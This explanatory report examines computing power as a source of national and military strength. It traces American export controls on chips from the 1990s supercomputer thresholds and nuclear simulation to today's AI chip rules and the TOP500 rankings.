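# Computing power as a source of national and military strength, and the dual-use problem of advanced chips

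## What computing power is, how it is measured, and what dual-use means

Computing power, or compute, is the number of calculations that a chip, a data centre or a country can perform in a given time. Governments have treated it as a source of national strength since weapon designers first simulated nuclear explosions on computers. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers. Today it mainly restricts exports of AI chips, which are processors built for the parallel arithmetic of artificial intelligence. Companies buy these chips by the hundred thousand to run chatbots and search engines, and armed forces also want them. A hospital and a missile laboratory may order the same chip, and this dual use makes the trade hard to govern.

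### Counting operations

Engineers rate chips by how many operations they can perform per second. An operation is one basic calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. A teraflop is a trillion operations per second, and a petaflop is a thousand teraflops.

A chip's speed rating is hard to interpret without knowing how precise the numbers are. A computer can store a number in 64 bits (binary digits), which gives about sixteen significant decimal digits, or in 8 bits, which gives one or two. Simulations of physical processes usually need the longer numbers, but AI models can work with the shorter ones, which chips process much faster. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, lists its H100 at 67 teraflops in 64-bit matrix arithmetic and 3,958 teraflops in 8-bit. The 8-bit figure assumes that the chip can skip many zeros in the data. Without that assumption,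 the speed is half as high, 1,979 teraflops, which engineers call the dense speed.

American export rules adjust for precision by multiplying a chip's speed in teraflops by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. The result is called total processing performance, or TPP. The H100 runs at 1,979 teraflops with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. With 16-bit numbers, the speed halves and the length doubles, so the TPP stays the same.

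To add up different makes of chip, researchers tend to use another unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's dense 8-bit speed by that of an H100, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. The world's stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The chips alone would draw more than 10 gigawatts, around twice the average consumption of New York City.

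These units favour AI work. Nvidia rates its newest chip, the Rubin, at 17.5 petaflops in dense 8-bit arithmetic, which makes it worth nearly nine H100s. In 64-bit arithmetic it reaches 33 teraflops, no better than the H100. A laboratory simulating a detonation and a company training a chatbot would therefore value the same delivery very differently. Epoch AI calls the H100-equivalent an imperfect proxy because it is based on paper specifications.

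A chip's performance also depends on more than how fast it does arithmetic. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 3.35 terabytes a second, so reading all of it takes about 24 thousandths of a second. If a language model fills that memory and the chip has to read all of it for each new word, one user gets at most about 42 words a second, however fast the arithmetic. Interconnect, the wiring between chips, matters just as much for large jobs. An H100 can exchange data with its neighbours at 900 gigabytes a second, and links of this kind let engineers join thousands of chips into a cluster that works on one problem. With slow links, the same chips can still handle many small jobs, but they sit idle for much of the time on a very large one.

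Training builds an AI model from data, and inference runs the finished model. Training runs are the largest single computing jobs. Sastry, Heim and colleagues reported in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the compute behind notable training runs had doubled about every six months since 2010. Chips improved much more slowly, so developers made up the difference by buying more of them. Running one copy of a finished model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, but serving millions of users takes far more. Inference accounted for 60% of Google's energy use for machine learning from 2019 to 2021.

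A government that denies a rival a huge cluster may delay the rival's next model, but this does much less to stop the rival from running an existing model that has been published or stolen.

### Why governments control chips

The three technical inputs to AI are data, algorithms and compute, known in the field as the AI triad. AI also takes skilled people, but governments cannot count them well, and a free country cannot lock them up to control their skills. Data and algorithms are information. Once someone publishes a method, anyone can copy it for almost nothing, and taking down the original does little to stop that. Sastry and colleagues cite the RSA encryption algorithm, which the American government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

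Chips are physical objects, so two people cannot use the same second of a chip's time, and whoever holds it can disconnect everyone else. Customs officers can count chips, and large clusters are hard to hide because they use so much power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. A satellite photograph can reveal a data centre, but not which model its operators are running or for whom.

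Few firms can make advanced chips. Nvidia designs its processors and sends the designs to TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, whose factories print the circuits onto silicon. To print the finest patterns, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength. The Dutch company ASML is their only supplier, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*.

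TSMC's position is nearly as strong. It took a record 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Those figures cover all contract chips. TSMC's share of advanced chips has been even higher, at about 90% in 2020. Packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, is another bottleneck. Nvidia had reportedly reserved more than 60% of TSMC's main advanced packaging line for 2025 and 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025*.

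Chip design is somewhat less concentrated. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, or 65.5% of the total in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google shipped 976,000 and China's Huawei 132,000.

So a government with influence over one Dutch, one Taiwanese and one Californian company has influence over most of the supply. It is uncertain how long this will last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that governments are already running out of time to exploit this concentration. SMIC's sales grew by 20% in one quarter of 2026, though from a low base, and the figure covers all its products.

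### What dual-use means

In ordinary speech, dual-use means useful to both civilians and soldiers. The legal definition behind American export controls, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, is broader. It covers any item that has "civilian applications and military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, or law-enforcement-related applications" (U.S. Code, *Definitions*).

That covers a very wide range of goods. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, a note on the Act in a Berkeley law journal, points out that laptop processors can run advanced weapons and that weapon makers can reuse chips from washing machines and breast pumps. Knowing that an item is dual-use therefore reveals little about it. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 730*, the regulations cover any item that warrants control, whether or not it is dual-use, unless another agency has exclusive charge of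 it.

The working standard lies in the Act's statement of policy. Officials are to restrict goods that would make a "significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, to the detriment of American security, and to do so only after full consideration of the cost to the American economy. The same passage of the U.S. Code includes a warning that controls by one country alone generally work less well on goods that buyers can easily find elsewhere. (American defence procurement law has a separate definition, in Counsel Stack's *10 U.S.C. § 4801*: dual-use products are those capable of meeting both military and nonmilitary requirements. For a procurement officer that is closer to a recommendation.)

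The main international agreement on the subject is the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate their controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. Each country enforces the controls under its own laws. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Best Practice Documents* (2018) set a narrower standard than the American definition, covering goods that are "major or key elements" in a country's own development, production, use or enhancement of military capabilities. Members also weigh whether the item is available outside the group, whether export controls on it would be effective, and whether it can be specified clearly and objectively. Under the guidance, members should leave general commercial materials and components off the stricter Sensitive List.

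AI chips fit these criteria awkwardly because they are easy to specify but also about as general and commercial as a component can be. *Double-edged tech*, by the European think tank CFG, found no widely accepted multilateral framework that explicitly classed AI compute as dual-use.

The term "dual-use" causes trouble partly because it covers two different situations. Some goods have distinct civilian and military uses that a supplier or an inspector can tell apart. In the 1990s, for example, the American government deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate and kept the accurate one for its forces. Ammonium nitrate is a harder case because farmers and bomb makers buy the same compound, but the bomb maker still has to mix it with fuel.

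An AI chip is a general-purpose good, with no separate civilian and military functions. Cremean describes software that recognises harmless flying objects, which engineers could retrain on different data to recognise incoming missiles. The chip performs the same kind of multiplication in both cases. Its owner decides how to use it and can quickly change that use. CFG argues that treating every such chip as a security concern would be an overreaction, because several American universities each hold between 100 and 300 H100s for ordinary research.

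### Licences, thresholds and lists

The State Department licenses exports of weapons. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates exports of commercial goods with military potential and publishes a list of controlled items. An exporter needs a government licence before sending a listed item to certain countries.

The export control list sets performance thresholds for chips, such as those BIS introduced for AI chips in 2022. Exporters must apply for a license to export a chip above the threshold. Anyone with a specification sheet can check whether a chip exceeds it. But the speed of a general-purpose chip doesn't show what the buyer will use it for, and a threshold gives manufacturers a reason to design chips that fall just below it.

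An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the goods. For example, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips intended for data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries abroad (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design*, 2026). BIS was responding to remote access, the practice of renting time on chips that stay in somebody else's data centre. The Act applies to "items", meaning commodities, software and technology. An hour of rented computing is not obviously any of these, which may be why BIS applied the control to the chips instead.

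The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also restricts exports to specific foreign organisations, which it names on its Entity List. Exports to them need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. Listed companies can respond by buying through subsidiaries, so in September 2025 BIS extended the licence requirement to any firm at least half owned by listed ones, as Husch Blackwell's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China* describes. The US government suspended the extension about six weeks later as part of a trade deal with China. The suspension now runs through 10 January 2027, under BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

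Controls on use and users work only if someone can find out what happens after the sale. BIS can regulate a change of user or use within one foreign country as an "in-country transfer", so a university that passes controlled chips to a weapons institute in the same country may be breaking American law. Ansari observes, however, that the chip rules depend on being able to verify users after the sale, detect diversion through third countries and keep restricted buyers from renting equivalent compute, and that the rules don't provide the means to do any of this.

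### Three claims and a test

People who argue about chips and national power often treat three different claims as one. The weakest is that compute is useful to armed forces, which is true but does not distinguish it from other useful goods, such as lorries.

The claim that compute limits what armed forces can do is a stronger one. It means that with less compute, they would fail at something important or do it much worse. Evidence for this has to consider the alternatives. An order from a military laboratory for a hundred AI chips shows that the laboratory wanted them, but not whether older chips, a smaller model or another month of waiting would have done nearly as well. Sastry and colleagues think compute matters a great deal for the most capable general-purpose models, but note that specialised systems can perform impressively on much less, and that governments will probably need something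 other than compute controls for small-scale military AI.

The claim that a country with more compute is stronger holds only if the national total matters and the state can use that compute when needed. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Presumably most of it was used for their own products and their customers' work, and counting chips doesn't show how much of it counts as American military strength.

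A 1998 study from Stanford University offers a way to discipline the argument, at least where export controls are concerned. According to *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, controls on powerful computers can be effective only if three premises hold:

1. There are problems of great national security importance that nobody can solve without such computers, or that people can solve only in "severely degraded forms".
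2. There are countries of concern with both the scientific and the military means to pursue those problems.
3. The computers have features that make effective control possible.

The first premise holds only if the work would fail or suffer badly without the machines; it isn't enough for them to be useful. The premises also affect where officials should set a threshold. A threshold that is too low tries to control machines that anyone can buy anywhere, while one that is too high lets the rival get what it needs without a licence. No threshold will be effective if the important work runs well on machines that are already everywhere.

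The Stanford researchers, who were judging the supercomputers of the 1990s, concluded that controls were still viable but "much weaker than in the past", because it was getting harder to find applications that strongly met all three premises. The last section applies their test to every case, including those involving AI chips.

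## Nuclear weapon simulation and the supercomputer export controls of the 1990s

Nuclear weapon designers were among the first to need more arithmetic than people could do. To predict how a bomb will behave, they have to know how a shell of metal moves when explosives squeeze it, how fast neutrons multiply inside it, and how much energy the bomb releases before it flies apart. The equations are well known but too complex to solve exactly, so designers divide the bomb into small cells and calculate what happens in each cell over many tiny time steps.

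In the Second World War, staff at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory in New Mexico, calculated bomb designs with slide rules, desk calculators and punched-card machines. ENIAC, an early electronic computer that the US Army had ordered for artillery tables, ran a hydrogen bomb calculation as its first big job in the winter of 1945. The weapons laboratories kept buying the fastest machines for decades, and Los Alamos received the first Cray-1, the best known early supercomputer, in 1976.

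Until the United States stopped underground nuclear testing in 1992, its weapon designers could check their calculations against test explosions. Under the Stockpile Stewardship Program, scientists now use simulations and smaller experiments to certify that ageing warheads would still work. The Energy Department, which owns the weapons laboratories, buys computers for this work. The fastest of these in late 1998 was Blue Pacific, at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California, with 5,856 processors and a peak speed of 3.8 teraflops.

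Livermore's current machine is El Capitan. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists its measured speed as 1.809 exaflops, or about 1.8 million teraflops. It ranked second in the world in November 2026, behind a Chinese computer, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). *El Capitan*, a profile based on the laboratory's own figures, gives the machine's theoretical peak as 2.79 exaflops, more than 700,000 times that of Blue Pacific. A sister machine, Tuolumne, does unclassified work such as climate research.

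### Why three dimensions cost so much

Many warhead parts are symmetrical around one axis, like a bottle. A designer can model such a part as a single flat slice, because every slice through the axis looks the same. As the part ages, a crack or patch of corrosion in one place breaks this symmetry, so the model has to cover the whole solid.

Suppose the slice is 500 cells wide and 500 long, which makes 250,000 cells. Adding 500 cells in the third direction gives 125 million, and each step of the calculation takes 500 times as much work. If the designer halves the width of every cell to get finer detail, the slice has four times as many cells and the solid has eight times as many. The time steps also have to be half as long, or a shock wave would jump over cells, so the total work grows eightfold for the slice and sixteenfold for the solid.

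In the 1990s American officials rated computers in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. In 1999 a House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported on how China had acquired American military technology. It found that computers of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS were useful for two-dimensional models of warheads, while complete three-dimensional models needed a million or more. A million MTOPS is 100 to 500 times as much, about the increase needed to extend a two-dimensional grid by 100 to 500 cells in a third direction.

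A million MTOPS is roughly one teraflop, although the formulas differ. A single H100 is far above that level, at 67 teraflops in 64-bit arithmetic, but it has much less memory than the supercomputers of the time. It has 80 gigabytes, while Blue Pacific had 2.6 terabytes.

A trustworthy simulation requires test data as well as a fast computer. Scientists check a model by simulating a past test and comparing the result with what their instruments recorded, and the model becomes less reliable the more a design differs from those they have tested. The United States carried out more than a thousand tests and China 45. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), the audit agency of Congress, describes an Energy Department study of how faster computers would help other countries' nuclear programmes. The department finished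 the study in June 1998 and concluded that China's programme would benefit most, particularly under a test ban. Russia would gain less because it already had so much test data. India and Pakistan had tested devices in May 1998, and the new data might help them make better use of computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS.

A country can build a nuclear bomb without a supercomputer. The designers of the first atomic weapons used slide rules, as McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) point out in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a briefing for Congress. American designers produced modern thermonuclear warheads on machines of about the same class as the Cray-1, which could perform at most 160 million operations a second. By 1998 an ordinary personal computer with a Pentium II chip was rated at 408 MTOPS. According to GAO's companion report, also called *Export Controls* (1998), a new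 nuclear state could probably make only simple weapons, and a personal computer was adequate for those. The Cox committee, which was much more worried about the computer trade, agreed that warhead design did not require high-performance machines.

So the need was real but narrow. It was greatest for a state that had advanced warheads but little test data and had given up testing, and China fitted that description best.

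### Safeguards on the first sales

Early supercomputers were fairly easy to control because manufacturers made few of them, they were large, and a customer could hardly run one without the maker's engineers. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two producers, negotiated a plan for controlling sales to other countries (Johnston 1998, *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*). Officials could attach conditions to a sale, and by the late 1990s they had 36 to choose from, such as daily inspection of the machine's usage logs or a quarterly audit by an independent consultant.

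India was an early test of this approach. In the late 1980s the American government let Cray Research sell India a computer for forecasting the monsoon, but it approved a less powerful model than India had asked for and restricted who could use it and for what. The caution had a technical basis, because bomb models and weather models use similar methods. Metal under the pressure of high explosives flows like a fluid, so both kinds of model divide a volume into cells and calculate the flow between them.

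Cray applied in 1990 to sell India another supercomputer. The sale collapsed in 1993 after years of review. By then, Indian engineers had built their own machine and were marketing it against Cray's. Johnston reports that Willard Workman of the US Chamber of Commerce called the case "a horror story". Opponents of proliferation replied that the delay had held up India's covert weapons work for four years. They added that Cray had not lost the order to a foreign competitor, since India would not have needed to build its own computer if it could have bought one elsewhere.

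Both sides had a point. Industry pointed to the lost sale and the new competitor, while its opponents pointed to the years by which the controls had delayed India. The value of that delay is hard to judge, because India had exploded its first nuclear device in 1974, long before it had a supercomputer.

### The four tiers of 1996

By the early 1990s, ordinary office workstations were approaching 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), the speed at which the rules classed a computer as a supercomputer. Luke Alexander of Sun Microsystems, a workstation maker, complained to Congress that its products had an average life of 18 months, so a slow licence review could take up much of the period when customers wanted them. The Council on Competitiveness, which favoured freer trade, estimated that the remaining controls meant about $640 million in lost sales and 12,240 lost jobs.

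President Bill Clinton, who had campaigned on economic security and had strong support among Californian technology firms, was sympathetic. His administration raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994 and to 2,000 in January 1996. The 1996 rules sorted countries into four tiers by risk.

| Tier | Countries | When an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia | Never |
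| 2 | 106, including Latin America, South Korea and South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, above 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| 4 | 7, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea | Almost always, and officials would normally refuse |

In tier 3, whether an export needed a licence depended on the buyer as well as the machine. A company could ship a 5,000 MTOPS computer to a Chinese bank without a licence, but not to a Chinese missile institute. This early form of end-use control could in principle let officials stop military sales without stopping other trade. But exporters had to work out which kind of buyer they had, and some officials and company staff told GAO that computer makers lacked the information to do this, especially in China.

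Exports of high-performance computers rose from 301 machines in the 1995 fiscal year to 3,330 in 1997, while the number of licences the Commerce Department approved for them fell from 395 to 42. The earlier export figure includes some machines below 2,000 MTOPS and the later one excludes them, so the real growth was larger. Most of the computers went to allies. Tier 3 countries received 220 of the 3,967 that American companies exported between January 1996 and September 1997, or 5.5%.

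### Machines in the wrong hands

In February 1997 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, announced that his ministry had acquired American supercomputers for Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The American government had turned down requests from Hewlett-Packard and IBM to sell such machines to the ministry. Silicon Graphics, which supplied the Chelyabinsk-70 computers, had never asked for a licence. Its head, Edward McCracken, said Russian officials had described the work as environmental science.

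The laboratory's formal name, the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics, does not mention weapons, but the Commerce Department's own directory of Russian defence organisations listed it as a nuclear weapons design facility, and the laboratory acknowledged this on its website. News reports put the computers at about 4,500 MTOPS, above the limit for military customers but below the limit for civilian ones, so the legality of the sale depended on who the customer was. Johnston cites a GAO estimate that the machines, joined together, might have reached 9,000 or even 14,000 MTOPS.

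An IBM subsidiary sold computers to a second Russian weapons laboratory, Arzamas-16. In July 1998 the subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. GAO counted 17 computers sent illegally to a Russian weapons laboratory.

China was a larger market. The Cox committee calculated that it might have received 603 American high-performance computers since 1996. This total is uncertain because it combines 146 machines exported without individual licences in 1996 and 1997, 434 that companies said they intended to ship in the first nine months of 1998, and 23 covered by licences, some dating from 1994. About 77% of the computers were below 4,000 MTOPS. The committee judged that China was using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work, but acknowledged that it had little information on what each machine was used for.

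Congress had tried to fix this with a law in November 1997 that required companies to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and required officials to check each one after delivery. A year later, officials had completed one check in China. The Chinese government had refused all visits until June 1998, when it agreed to them on its own terms. A Chinese ministry would do the checking, if it chose to, and only in the first six months after a computer arrived.

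More visits might not have helped much. Staff at the American weapons laboratories told GAO that it is easy to conceal how a computer is being used, so an inspector could confirm little beyond the machine's location.

The system occasionally worked. A Hong Kong dealer had sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a civilian institute in Beijing, but in 1997 it turned up in Changsha with a buyer linked to the Chinese military. When American officials enquired, the Chinese trade ministry told them the paperwork was fictitious, and Sun got the computer back that November.

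Foreign nationals could use American supercomputers without owning one. Five American universities helped the weapons laboratories with simulation methods. According to the Cox committee, up to half of the students and staff who had access to the laboratories' computers through this work were foreign nationals. American law could treat such access as an export, but Commerce officials could not recall any licence application from the laboratories.

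### The dispute over the evidence

The argument for relaxing the controls in 1996 came from a Stanford study that Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart completed in 1995 for the Commerce and Defense departments. They argued that how well a computer can be controlled depends on its power, size and price, how many units the maker sells, whether it sells them directly or through dealers, and how easily owners can upgrade them. About two years after a model goes on sale, its first buyers start to replace it, and the manufacturer loses track of where the old machines go.

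On this reasoning they concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already impossible to control and that those of 7,000 would be by 1997. Trying to enforce a lower limit would cost too much, discredit the controls and burden an important industry. A limit of 7,000 would still offer some protection, because many American military programs ran on computers at about that level or above 10,000.

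GAO accepted what the Stanford researchers said about the direction of technology but found little evidence for their numbers. The researchers had not estimated what it would cost to control the machines. Their thresholds were vague, and the number of units at which tracking became difficult could be 200 or several thousand. They also had not assessed what countries such as China could do with the computers, although the two departments had asked them to. Goodman said that the government's data were too poor for that, and the study recommended collecting better data. The administration went ahead without the better data. Its officials couldn't explain to GAO why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS when their main study had concluded that computers below 4,000 couldn't be controlled.

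The auditors also disputed the claim that the computers were freely available. American subsidiaries, which had to obey American rules, dominated sales abroad. Two of the three large Japanese makers reported no sales to tier 3 countries, and American firms could not name a sale there that they had lost to a foreign competitor. India's own machines reached perhaps 2,000 MTOPS. China claimed 13,000 MTOPS for its latest model, a figure American officials could not confirm.

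The Commerce Department replied that GAO's test of whether foreign makers would supply the computers was a "Cold War concept" that no longer made much sense. In open markets, it said, the number of machines already in circulation worldwide mattered, not whether a Japanese firm would sell one to Beijing. It added that many military tasks ran well on computers whose spread nobody could control, and that computers were not a "choke point" for military production. This was a serious argument that directly concerned the first of the Stanford premises, but when the auditors asked for supporting research, the department cited only the 1995 study. The Defense Department said that it had considered the risks but gave GAO no new documents to show how. Its own list of critical technologies described high-performance computing as important for modern warfare and for weapons of mass destruction.

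GAO was right about the state of the evidence in 1996, since the administration had relaxed the rules without knowing what U.S. rivals would do with the machines. But the Commerce Department turned out to be closer to the truth about whether the controls could last, and GAO itself provided the best confirmation two years later.

### Clustering

In April 1998, staff at Los Alamos spent four days and $150,000 building a cluster called Avalon from 70 ordinary processors. It was rated at 37,905 MTOPS, or about 540 for each processor. An exporter could have sent every part to a civilian or military buyer in China without a licence, but the finished machine's rating was more than five times the limit for civilian buyers.

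In August 2000 President Clinton raised the tier 3 limit to 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers. Engineers had already built clusters of uncontrolled computers that reached about 70,000, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). A new processor due that autumn was rated at 6,100 MTOPS, so a computer with four of them would reach about 24,000 and stay below the limit. Three such computers would total about 72,000 on paper. Analysts at Livermore estimated that linking machines in this way added only 10 to 30% to their price, and they warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". GAO called the control system ineffective.

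Adding up processors' ratings exaggerates what a cluster can do, however, because the processors spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. In the late 1990s a well-tuned program on a Cray could run at 80 to 90% of the machine's peak speed, while programs on parallel computers typically managed 10 to 20%. A cluster rated at 70,000 MTOPS would therefore sustain 7,000 to 14,000, less than the 17,000 to 19,000 of a Cray C90 rated at only 21,000.

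Clusters were also harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand, although Livermore's analysts thought this would trouble China and India less because skilled labour was cheap there. A limit on single machines could still have some effect on problems that cannot be divided among separate processors working at the same time, and on those, such as battlefield problems, that need an answer too quickly for a cluster. The White House report that mentioned these exceptions did not say which problems they were.

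The MTOPS rating depended mostly on a processor's clock speed and left out how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory or exchange it with other processors. In 1997 a group of government and industry specialists found that a computer's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two. By 2000 officials and manufacturers agreed that the measure was no longer valid.

Engineers still face this problem. TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) lists El Capitan at 1.809 exaflops on the benchmark that determines its rank, but at only 17.41 petaflops, about 1% as much, on a second benchmark that depends more on moving data. Much physical simulation is more like the second benchmark.

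GAO collected twelve ideas for replacing the performance measure or the export control system, and most of them did not address clusters. One proposal was to count processors, but specialists disagreed on what a processor was. Another was to restrict the switches and cables that connect computers, but factories all over the world made them. Tags that reported a computer's location would need the buyer's cooperation, and even remote monitoring could not show what the computer was being used for.

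Officials in the Defense Department's computing programme suggested one of the more promising ideas, which was to control machines by how fast data travels between processor and memory, because this speed distinguished the old type of supercomputer. Industry experts thought the world market for these machines was about 300 a year, few enough for officials to plausibly track.

GAO also criticised how the White House had justified the new limit. The law required the president to report on every significant military use of computers up to the new level. The 1998 Stanford study had identified 172 such uses, and the president's report covered 22. The Defense Department answered that the reports gave examples because military uses of computing were "almost ubiquitous" and many of them could run on almost any machine. Even if that is true, it doesn't justify setting the limit at 28,000 MTOPS, because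 it would be a reason to have no limit at all.

The Energy Department welcomed GAO's proposal for a panel of experts to look for alternatives. Commerce and Defense accepted most of the findings about clusters and MTOPS but said they were already studying the matter, though neither gave GAO any evidence of a wider study.

### From 2,000 to 190,000

The threshold for military buyers in tier 3 rose 95-fold in six years. It went from 2,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 28,000 in August 2000. President Clinton raised it to 85,000 in January 2001, just before he left office, and President George W. Bush raised it to 190,000 a year later.

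Officials mostly followed the market when they set export thresholds. For the August 2000 change, they asked manufacturers what they expected to sell in the next six months, learned that eight-processor computers of 26,000 MTOPS would be common by early 2001, and set the threshold just above that. This kept the licensing office from having to process too many applications for ordinary office equipment, but it also meant that the threshold had little to do with what a weapon designer needed.

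Even the 190,000 MTOPS limit was less than a fifth of the million MTOPS that the Cox committee gave for complete three-dimensional models, so the rule still nominally covered the computers that mattered most. Clusters of smaller computers made that protection doubtful. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, a new desktop computer in 2004 was rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. If ratings are simply added together, 16 of the fastest desktops would match the limit and 84 would reach a million.

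In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 to keep the special rules Congress had made for supercomputer exports in 1997. By January 2006 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had replaced MTOPS with a measure in teraflops.

### Game consoles

In March 2000 Sony began selling the PlayStation 2 in Japan. A few weeks later the Japanese trade ministry classified the console as a general-purpose product related to conventional weapons, because its fast graphics processing might help guide a missile. Anyone taking more than 50,000 yen's worth of such goods out of the country needed a licence. The console cost 39,800 yen, so a traveller could take only one abroad without a licence. Sony eventually sold more than 150 million worldwide, so the licence rule probably did not keep the chip from any army that wanted it.

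The US Air Force did put the next model, the PlayStation 3, to military use. In 2010 its research laboratory in Rome, New York, finished Condor, a cluster of about 1,700 of the consoles, some graphics processors and ordinary servers. Condor cost about $2 million and had a peak speed of around 500 teraflops in 32-bit arithmetic, which suits images better than nuclear physics. The laboratory used it to process radar and satellite pictures. The consoles were a cheap source of computing power because Sony had priced them low, expecting to earn its money from games.

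The project depended on a feature that let owners install another operating system. Sony removed that feature in a software update in April 2010, citing security. The Air Force could keep its consoles working by never updating them, but it could no longer count on buying suitable replacements for any that broke.

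## China's Tianhe supercomputers and the ranking of nations by their fastest machine

Researchers first ranked the world's most powerful supercomputers in 1993, for a small conference in Mannheim. They compiled a second list later that year, found the comparison useful, and have published the TOP500 every June and November since, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). China first led the list in November 2010, with a computer that a military university had built from American processors. The American government later cut off the university's access to those processors. As of November 2026, a Chinese computer with Chinese-designed processors leads the list.

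### What the test rewards

To enter a computer in the list, its owner runs High Performance Linpack, a program that solves a huge set of simultaneous equations, and submits the speed. The current leader, LineShine in Shenzhen, solved 37,647,359 equations with as many unknowns, according to *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* by Jack Dongarra (2026), a co-founder of the list. The standard method needs about 3.6 × 10²² operations for this, or two-thirds of the cube of the number of equations. At 2.198 exaflops, the run must have lasted about four and a half hours.

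The equations have about 1.4 quadrillion coefficients, which fill 11 of the machine's 13 petabytes of memory. Solving them takes about 25 million operations per coefficient, so a processor can do a great deal of arithmetic on each block of numbers before it needs to fetch the next. A machine with fast arithmetic can therefore score well on Linpack even if its memory is slow.

The list's second benchmark, HPCG, is harder to do well on because it depends more on moving data, as physical simulation does. Japan's Fugaku has less than a quarter of El Capitan's speed on Linpack but is only 8% slower on HPCG, so a weather forecaster might treat the two as equals. LineShine also leads on HPCG, with 22.00 petaflops, so it ranks first on either benchmark. But it comes fourth, at less than half El Capitan's speed, on a test that allows less precise numbers, as AI work does.

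### A league table of nations

The list suits newspapers because it gives each machine one number and one country, and the leader can change twice a year. When LineShine took first place, the Associated Press framed it as a contest between two countries in its headline, *Chinese supercomputer displaces US machines as world's fastest* (2026). Chinese officials have read the list the same way. In 2021 the foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian answered new American restrictions by pointing out that Chinese supercomputers were still taking the lead.

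Ranking nations by their fastest machine makes some sense. A machine of this size takes chip designers, network engineers, programmers, tens of megawatts of power and a government willing to pay. First place is good evidence that a country can bring all of that together once, but poor evidence of how much computing it has in total, partly because entry to the ranking is voluntary.

In November 2020 China had 214 of the 500 systems and the United States had 113, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war*. Xinhua reports 18 for China and 163 for the United States in November 2026. China is unlikely to have lost nine-tenths of its large computers in six years, so Chinese owners probably stopped reporting new ones while the old ones dropped off the bottom of the list.

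AI companies also mostly stay off the list, though Microsoft's Eagle was seventh in June 2026. The November list had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever, which Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links to AI data centres taking the new hardware. Going by its specifications, LineShine can perform about 40 exaflops of 8-bit arithmetic, equivalent to some 20,000 H100s, or little more than a thousandth of the world's stock of AI chips.

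### Eighty thousand Intel chips

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), in Changsha, is a research institution of China's armed forces. Its Tianhe ("Milky Way") computers also serve civilian science, mostly from national supercomputing centres in other cities. Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 both contained American processors. Tianhe-1A led the TOP500 list in November 2010, and Tianhe-2, which was ready two years earlier than expected, took first place in June 2013.

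TOP500 (2013) put Tianhe-2 at 33.86 petaflops, about twice the speed of the American machine it displaced. Its 16,000 nodes held 32,000 Intel Xeon processors and 48,000 Intel Xeon Phi coprocessors, separate chips that speed up the arithmetic. Intel's *Milky Way-2 Wins #1 Supercomputer in the World According to Top500.Org* named NUDT as the designer and praised the machine's energy efficiency. ITPro's *Intel tops high-performance computing list with Xeon Phi* reported that Intel expected scientists to use it for life sciences, geophysics and weather. Tianhe-2 went to a centre in Guangzhou and led six consecutive TOP500 lists.

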